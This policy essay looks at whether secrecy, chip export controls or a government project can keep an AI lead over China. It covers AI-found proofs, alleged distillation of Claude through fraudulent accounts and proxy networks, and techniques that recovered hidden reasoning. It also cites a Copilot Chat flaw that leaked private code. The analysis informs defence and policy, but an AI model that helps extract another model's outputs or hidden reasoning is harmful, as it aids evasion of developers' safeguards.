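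Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI, including OpenAI's models, to work on problems about fluid flow, and announced several results. Twelve hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a closely related and more famous problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted starting the effort after hearing rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote.

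According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's proof in 88 hours, and checking it by computer took another 17. A rumor could therefore have ended Anthropic's head start in less than a week.

It is still uncertain whether OpenAI got more than a rumor. Sébastien Bubeck, speaking for OpenAI, told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs, and Altman said the two approaches looked different. But Axios reports that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That would be a new kind of leak, in which researchers give a competitor information by using its AI.

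A rumor about a training method would probably take longer to exploit than a rumor about a proof. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a developer has to train models to find out whether a method works, and the biggest training runs are slow and expensive. Even so, the developer would still learn from the rumor which experiments to try first.

### When others find it too

Several groups can discover the same idea at about the same time without a leak. Both Navier–Stokes teams had relied heavily on the same earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. In the following three months, Anthropic and OpenAI made similar discoveries at least three more times.

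The first concerned the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced in late October 2026 that the hypothesis was false, and Anthropic then released its own refutation, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic dates its core algorithm to October 16, nine days before the date on OpenAI's paper, and describes the two results as independent. The public record doesn't show when OpenAI's model found its algorithm.

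Anthropic's internal model produced 14 million tokens of output without human help, which would cost less than $70 at the running cost that RAND cited for models in 2024. The model probably costs more to run, and the figure excludes failed attempts, which can be numerous. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it tried for the October release. Even so, a rival with an equally good model could afford to look for many such results.

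On November 23 both companies released proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP≠VNP, under which some algebraic calculations have no efficient method. The releases came about four hours apart, and the proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Anthropic published first and proved the stronger result (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI more likely had its own proof ready than copied Anthropic's, since a copy would probably have matched the stronger result. But companies can hold a finished proof until a competitor publishes, so the four-hour gap is weak evidence of how far apart the discoveries were.

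The third case matters more for national security. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

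They also withheld the exact dates, so it is unclear how much the discoveries overlapped. The companies may have found the same weakness or different ones, weeks or months apart. The word "separately" suggests that neither company used the other's results, but a rumor may still have prompted one company's work, as one did for OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

The companies evidently don't expect the secret to last. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and they moved up their plans to replace their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. For this purpose, secrecy needs to last only until enough people have switched to safer systems. Rivals may benefit from learning through the announcement that there is something to find, but without it fewer people would have a reason to switch.

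All these discoveries are in mathematics, and the discovery of AI training methods may follow a different pattern. A company might discover a method by accident during a large experiment that nobody else can afford. But the cases suggest that models of similar ability, given the same published research, often solve the same problem at about the same time.

This limits how long secrecy can delay a rival. Suppose any model above a certain level can find an idea, and the rival's models will reach that level some months after the leader's. If the rival looks for the idea as soon as its models are capable of finding it, secrecy delays the rival by roughly that gap. For a Chinese developer, the delay would currently be about four to nine months. Secrecy could help keep the present gap from shrinking, but it would not turn a lead of months into one of years. The delay could be longer if the rival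 needs the secret idea to build a model that good, or lacks the chips for a thorough search.

### Does automated research make secrecy easier?

If AI does most of the research, fewer people need to know the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. With *n* people, the chance that nobody reveals it in a given year is 0.99ⁿ.

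| People who know | Chance the secret survives a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 5 | 95% |

Automation might reduce the number of people who need to know the ideas from dozens, as Aschenbrenner estimated, to a handful. AI agents don't leak ideas by socializing or taking jobs with competitors, and a company can log everything they read and write.

People also can't explain what they don't understand. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". An employee who understood only parts of a training method could still copy the file, but would have trouble explaining the whole method to a new employer.

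But the agents also create security problems. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another, because it can see more than the person asking is allowed to. Outsiders can exploit them too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects, as researchers demonstrated in 2025. ISL4 therefore bans coding assistants that run on outside computers. A company could run its own models instead, but an automated researcher that combines ideas from many teams needs access to many compartments, and an attacker who took control of it would have the same access.

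If a company trains its next model on its own secret research, whoever steals the weights may also be able to extract some of the ideas from them. RAND's recommendations for ISL2 already include controlling the use of insights as training data. This is harder if the company wants the model to be good at AI research, because the company's unpublished experiments are probably among the most useful training data.

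Automation also makes it easier for rivals to discover the same ideas. A company with a good enough model can set thousands of agents to work on a problem as soon as it hears that someone else has solved it. Automation probably makes it easier to stop people from leaking an idea, but shortens the time before a capable rival finds it independently.

It also makes the secrecy of ideas depend on control of the models that produce them. Anyone with access to the model that found the cryptographic weaknesses might be able to find them again, even without seeing the original work. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop such attacks.

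## What can rivals learn from a model that is on sale?

An AI company can guard its weights and training methods and still give a lot away by selling access to the finished model. A rival that poses as a customer can distill the model, in roughly these steps:

1. The rival gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the responses.
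3. It trains its own model (the "student") to respond as the teacher did.
4. It tests the student on new prompts and collects more responses where the student is still weak.

The training adjusts the student's weights to minimize

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the teacher's response to it, and *p* is the probability that the student would give the same response. In an experiment described in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), students learned from 4,000 responses and never received the teacher's weights, training data or internal calculations. A rival therefore needs neither the weights file nor the training method. It does need a decent model to start from and the chips to train it.

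Developers also use teachers to write practice tasks, grade a student's attempts and clean up training data. Nathan Lambert says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better general name for the practice.

The United States could deter an attack with atomic bombs that it kept locked away, and it never sold anyone the use of one. AI companies, by contrast, make their money by letting strangers use their models.

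### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it sent two senators a letter accusing Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters, 2026). Together, the two disclosures covered about 45 million exchanges, each a prompt and a response. In September, Anthropic named seven companies and gave much larger numbers (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

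| Company | February and June disclosures | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
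| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |
| Total | About 45 million | About 190 million |

The periods overlap, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic produced the figures itself, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic linked accounts to their users through IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same users on their own systems.

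Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports chip export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. But the accusation also made investors wonder how well the company could defend its lead, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes a rebuttal by Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said the whole industry uses distillation. In the quoted remarks, Tian defends the technique but does not deny that the traffic took place. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which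 Anthropic accused three months later.

Other Americans have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1, so the claim can be true only of later versions.

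The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of copying. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, keeping at least some for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software, which could speed up its work even if Alibaba never trained on the results.

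### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

No public experiment or estimate separates what Chinese companies copied from what they worked out themselves. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, but do not measure how much it contributed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation gives a model a useful start in learning to reason, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same leading model twice, with and without outputs from American models, and only the companies could do that.

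Small experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on the model being trained. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small, weak model on reasoning written out by three commercial models. The small model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone. On a harder test, it scored between 12 and 16 percent after training on the reasoning and 11 percent after training on questions and answers alone. In *DistillGuard* (2026), the model being trained was already fairly capable, and ordinary distillation from a larger model in the same family left its mathematics score almost unchanged, at 67.8 percent compared with 68.4 percent without distillation.

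The leading Chinese models are far stronger than either student model, but they also learned from far stronger teacher models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, though it gives no figures.

The closest thing to an estimate is a weak guess from Epoch AI, which calls its evidence patchy. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in text.

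A saving in computing power can be converted into time. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective computing power mentioned earlier, a method that saves a factor of *F* is worth about

12 × log *F* / log 15 months

If "several times" means three to five, distillation saves five to seven months. Without it, China's lag might grow from 4–9 months to 9–16 months, which would overlap with the lead of one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. The effect is probably smaller, because companies that lost access to American models would find other data.

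Release dates limit what some models could have copied. The agencies say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, as scaling01 notes. A government order took Fable 5 offline for 18 of those days, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). That left 19 days of access, which might be enough to improve a model late in its training, but Fable 5 can't explain most of what K3 could do when it was announced. Older Claude models might explain more.

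There is also some dispute about how good the copies are. The White House said in an April memo that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

### Identity checks, detection and hidden reasoning

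Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it can make suspicious customers prove who they are. Chinese companies get around these controls with proxy services, which open accounts under false names or use stolen credentials. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

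Checking every customer would make this harder, but it would drive away some honest customers who just want to try the product. A rival could still buy other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

Detection costs less revenue, because the company blocks only accounts that behave oddly, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt. The evidence that it works is mixed. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba up to June 5 in its June letter, and 151 million from May to July in its September report. Unless Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after June 5. Anthropic had discovered the campaign by then but had not stopped it.

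Detection has to be nearly perfect because distillation doesn't need much data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Blocking 95 percent of MiniMax's traffic would still have left it with 5 billion tokens.

Zhipu's case is more encouraging. Anthropic says the company tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. One company's defenses may therefore just send distillers to a competitor.

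The three agencies recommend that companies share what they detect and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This could spoil the copied data, but an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no warning. The government has limited power to act itself because, as Osmonbekov reports, current export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation.

Companies can also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned most from full reasoning, less from summaries, and generally least from answers alone. In *DistillGuard*, training on answers without the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 68.4 percent to 31.4 percent. A real developer would notice the drop and discard the data, so hiding the reasoning would deny the developer a gain but would not make its model worse.

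Claude now shows summaries instead of its full reasoning. This probably loses Anthropic few sales, though customers lose a way to check how the model reached an answer. But several Chinese companies found ways to recover the full reasoning. One company tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added further protections, but it can't hide the code Claude writes, because customers are paying for working software.

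### Selling to fewer people, or to nobody

Withholding a model is a form of secrecy because it keeps rivals from seeing the model's outputs. In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. By September the company had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was on general sale. Meanwhile, companies were collecting millions of outputs from Claude Opus. This suggests that restricting release works much better than policing an open service, although a small leak through one of the selected users would be harder to notice.

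Anthropic had Mythos by February, according to the comment in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, and Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. If Fable 5 was about as capable as that first Mythos, rivals had to wait roughly four months before they could query a model that capable.

The delay that a company can gain this way has a limit. Suppose a rival could match a new model *D* months after it went on sale, with the help of distillation, or *T* months after the leader finished it, without that help. If the leader withholds the model for *w* months, the rival's delay is the smaller of

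*w* and *T* − *D*

With invented values of 6 months for *D* and 12 months for *T*, withholding the model for three months delays the rival by three months. Withholding it for nine months, or never releasing it, delays the rival by six. The delay can't exceed the time that distillation saves. If that is five to seven months, as estimated above, withholding the model for longer than that gives no further protection against distillation. It might still help protect the weights, because fewer servers would hold copies.

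Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would have an even smaller effect, setting some companies back only temporarily. The loss would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

Delaying a release is expensive. Since GPT-4, no model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, so a model delayed by four months could miss its whole time as the best on the market. If a competitor releases something similar in the meantime, the cautious company loses the sales, and rivals can distill the competitor's model instead. Customers might also turn to Chinese models. In a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), senators warned that case-by-case restrictions on American models could make Chinese ones seem cheaper, easier to get and more predictable.

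A company that never releases a model gives up the revenue from selling it. Until using the model for research is worth more than selling it, the company needs other products to pay for its next model.

A company can stop selling a model, but it can't recall weights it has published. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model, remove its safeguards or use it as a teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to keep using strong open models as teachers, so distillation would continue even if every American company closed its service. Abilities copied from a closed model can become just as hard to contain if the student's developer publishes the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do. American companies also benefit from published weights, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent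 ones now build products on Chinese open models.

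## Are advanced chips to AI what uranium was to the bomb?

A rival that steals a training method or distills a model still needs chips to use it. Many supporters of American export controls therefore rely more on denying China chips than on secrecy to preserve the American lead. The attempt to buy up the world's uranium in the 1940s is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union found ore elsewhere. But chips differ from uranium in several ways, some of which make denial easier.

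| | Uranium and fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries have ore, and a determined state can build plants to process it | A handful of companies control the critical steps |
| Substitutes | Almost none | More of a weaker chip, rented chips, more efficient methods |
| Smuggling | A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb | A leading developer needs tens of thousands of chips |
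| Renewal | Fissile material lasts for decades or longer | Chips fall behind within a few years |
| Having too little | No bomb | A weaker or later model, and fewer copies of it |

### Scarcer than uranium, but easier to do without

Stalin got much of his uranium by sending huge numbers of people to mine poor ore, but China can't get advanced chips just by adding workers. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. American controls keep those machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei, which designs China's best AI chips, is even shorter of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

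The need to keep replacing chips also helps the side imposing the controls. Kemp found that countries could eventually build centrifuges with ordinary tools, because a 1960s machine was still good enough to make a bomb. A 2022 chip can still train a 2022 model, but the leaders now train more advanced ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of new computing power sold doubles every nine months. If the world's total capacity grows at that rate, a fixed stockpile's share of it falls by 60 percent in a year and 84 percent in two. A single haul of smuggled chips therefore matters little after a few years, unlike the uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany, which did lasting damage to the embargo.

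Chip smugglers therefore have to move large quantities year after year, which leaves traces. In the biggest case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These traces have not stopped the trade. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, and reporters found dozens of dealers advertising them online.

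The biggest weakness of chip controls is that AI has no equivalent of the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A country with half that amount can't build a bomb, but a developer with half as many chips can still train a somewhat weaker model, or spend longer training the same one. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by wiring 384 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

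A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run. OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof. A country with an equally good model but a ninth of the chips would need about a month to do the same work.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 with slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that it sold China nearly 240,000 of them before the department closed the loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which were slow at training but good at running models, until the department restricted those too in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction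 in July, but China then limited imports itself. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In November 2025 the department suspended for a year a new rule covering companies owned by blacklisted ones (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 it began considering sales to China of the H200, a chip just below the best. One condition was that total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent American sales, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The department tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to sell advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand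 or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule's export controls on model weights, so the government was giving up a legal control over models while tightening its control over chips.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. ChinaTalk estimated China's supply by adding up the chips the country gets through every route. The third column gives the analyst's 90 percent confidence ranges.

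| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Epoch AI: Huawei will add 880,000 in 2026 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | King: 670,000–9 million |
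| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare results until they had finished, though the second acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million in 2025.

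Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to about 12 percent, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In Epoch's customs-based data, about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of about an eighth includes rented chips.

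Rented capacity is the least certain part. The upper figure of 9 million in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) counts everything cloud companies might have available to rent, and King thought the truth was probably near the lower figure. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centers for large training runs. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

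Companies generally treated such arrangements as legal until the November rule. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. The new rule requires a license for more than about 750.

China's own chips have relied partly on foreign components. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Even with it, Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

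### What secrecy adds to denial

The 15-fold yearly growth in effective computing power mentioned earlier, of which better methods contribute a factor of three, makes it possible to translate a shortage of chips into months. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much computing power as its rival, and the rival gets each new method *L* years late. The rival's effective computing power is then smaller by a factor of *k* × 3^*L*, which puts its models behind by

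12 × (log *k* + *L* log 3) / log 15 months

The table applies this to several sizes of American advantage. The second and third rows use Parrack's estimates for individual companies and for the two countries' companies together. The last row uses the think tank IFP's estimate of the computing power each country would obtain in 2026 under a complete export ban with no smuggling.

| American advantage in computing power | Rival gets methods at once | Six months late | A year late |
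|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3.5 times | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 9 times | 10 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 31 times | 15 months | 18 months | 20 months |

Secrecy that delays China's access to new methods by six months adds only a little over two months to its lag, because better methods account for about 40 percent of progress. Denying China chips adds more, mainly because the American advantage in chips is already large. A complete chip ban would give the United States a lead in the range of one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety, even if every method leaked immediately, but nobody has come close to enforcing such a ban.

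The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training, and that the ratio between their chip supplies stays constant. If China's supply grew more slowly than America's, its lag would increase. The formula also leaves out distillation and stolen weights, which would shorten the lag.

By this formula, the factors of three that Aschenbrenner guessed for chip controls and for leaked insights are each worth about five months.

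The two policies also make each other more effective. A method that triples efficiency gives its user the equivalent of two extra chips for every chip it already has. By stealing such a method, a company with 1,000 H100s would gain the equivalent of 2,000 more, and China as a whole would gain the equivalent of 5.6 million more, over six times what Huawei will produce in 2026. Denying a rival chips therefore reduces what it can gain from a stolen method, but a serious leak can undo years of denial.

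Denying a company the chips it needs also gives it a stronger reason to steal secret, efficient methods or to distill someone else's model.

### Have the controls held China back?

Supporters of the controls credit them with much of the remaining American lead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates, and still projects that its output of computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's that year to 2 percent in 2027. *A big lesson of my China visit*, from Understanding AI, concludes from visits to several Chinese AI companies that compute shortages were holding them back. The formula fits this view, since a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage would by itself put a Chinese competitor about six months behind, and the measured lag is four to nine months.

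But chips may not explain everything. Epoch found that the share of the world's chips owned by Chinese companies had been falling, while the lag went up and down between 2023 and 2025 rather than growing steadily. Distillation may have compensated for the smaller share, along with smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch's ownership figures don't include. Chinese developers may also have learned to get more out of each chip.

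Critics argue that the controls caused this by forcing Chinese companies to find efficient methods and make their own chips, and their usual example is DeepSeek. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* takes DeepSeek's success as proof that Chinese companies can innovate around the controls, but adds that the company could draw on Nvidia chips stockpiled before the ban. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that the loophole for the A800 and H800 enabled DeepSeek's rise. DeepSeek is therefore a poor test of how scarcity affects a company, because it had a good supply of chips that the controls were meant to stop.

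The critics have a better case on chipmaking. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports, which suggests that it wanted to protect its own chipmakers even if that meant having less computing power for a while. But China was subsidizing those chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls can't account for all of their growth.

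Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls might leave China with less computing power now but a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. That trade would favor the United States only if the next few years decide the contest.

Better evidence on efficiency would help settle the dispute. If scarcity leads to more efficient methods, Chinese companies should need less computing power than American ones to reach the same performance at the same date, without distilling American models. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check this. Even if Chinese companies do need less computing power, American companies could copy any methods they published and apply them to far more chips.

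Forecasts of Chinese chip production will be easier to check. The consultancy Futurum predicts in *Escape Velocity* that China will catch up in advanced memory in 2028 and in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch expects that Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and that Huawei's chips will trail by three to four years until at least 2030. If Futurum is right, the controls will have preserved the American lead for only a few years, though it would be unclear whether China would have caught up as quickly without them.

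Changes in export rules are the closest thing to an experiment on whether chips explain China's lag in AI. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would leave the United States with only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much computing power as China, which the formula converts into a lag of one to eight months. If China imported H200s on that scale and its models still trailed by as much as before, chips would not explain the gap well. But ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its count because US or Chinese regulators were still holding them up.

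The November rule will test the opposite change. Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If China lost all its rented capacity, its total would fall from about 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. By the formula, that would add only two months to its lag, and a single model release can move the measured gap by more than that. The effect should be easier to see over several years, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

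## Could a government AGI project match private AI spending?

A few private companies own most of the chips that give America its advantage, and they split them among competing projects and use many of them to serve customers. A government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could in principle pool the chips, keep the results secret and put one person in charge. The best-known official proposal for such a project came five months after *Situational Awareness*.

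### What the Commission asked for

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal is the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved.

The USCC suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before ordinary commercial ones. The USCC did not say how much money Congress should provide, and Reuters noted that it gave no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong,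 2024).

Neither measure involves secrecy. The USCC wanted the Manhattan Project's funding and priority, but did not ask for its access controls or compartmentalization. The closest it came to secrecy in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the proposal, was a separate recommendation to bar investors based in China from sitting on the boards of American companies in strategic industries or receiving their inside information.

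There was little evidence of a race. USCC commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the USCC's 793-page report, all of them in the recommendations. The report's technology chapter describes Chinese government efforts to build advanced AI models but concludes that the United States was ahead. The USCC also defined AGI in two incompatible ways, as AI at least as good as people and as AI better than the best people.

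Obsolete also reprinted a comment in which the writer Gwern relayed the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings in China. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project in 2024, only confidence that China could catch up a few years later and do better commercially. This evidence is secondhand and now two years old. In February 2025 Axios asked whether DeepSeek's progress had made the proposal more urgent. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed it, replied that he had told his colleagues at the time to assume that China could surprise them at any moment. DeepSeek is a private company, so its success is better evidence of Chinese ability than of a government race to AGI.

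Gwern also asked what the United States would do with AGI during the year or two before China had it. If it was unwilling to sabotage or attack Chinese projects, the lead would end, as the atomic monopoly did. The USCC's recommendation does not address this question.

Congress had not created the program by December 2026, but its defense act for fiscal 2026 set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to study AGI and other advanced AI (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The act also required the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

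### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

The phrase caught on in the executive branch. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order comparing its "urgency and ambition" to those of the Manhattan Project. The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), said that the mission was inspired by Apollo, the program that put people on the Moon.

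The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research and is not an attempt to build AGI. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and automating experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

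The order requires some secrecy. The platform must follow classification rules, and the department must vet outside users and make them comply with export controls. But these rules protect the government's own data and computers, and don't cover research that AI companies do elsewhere. The order also calls for student placements, commercial use of the results and, where appropriate, international collaboration. The department's annual report must cover the resulting publications.

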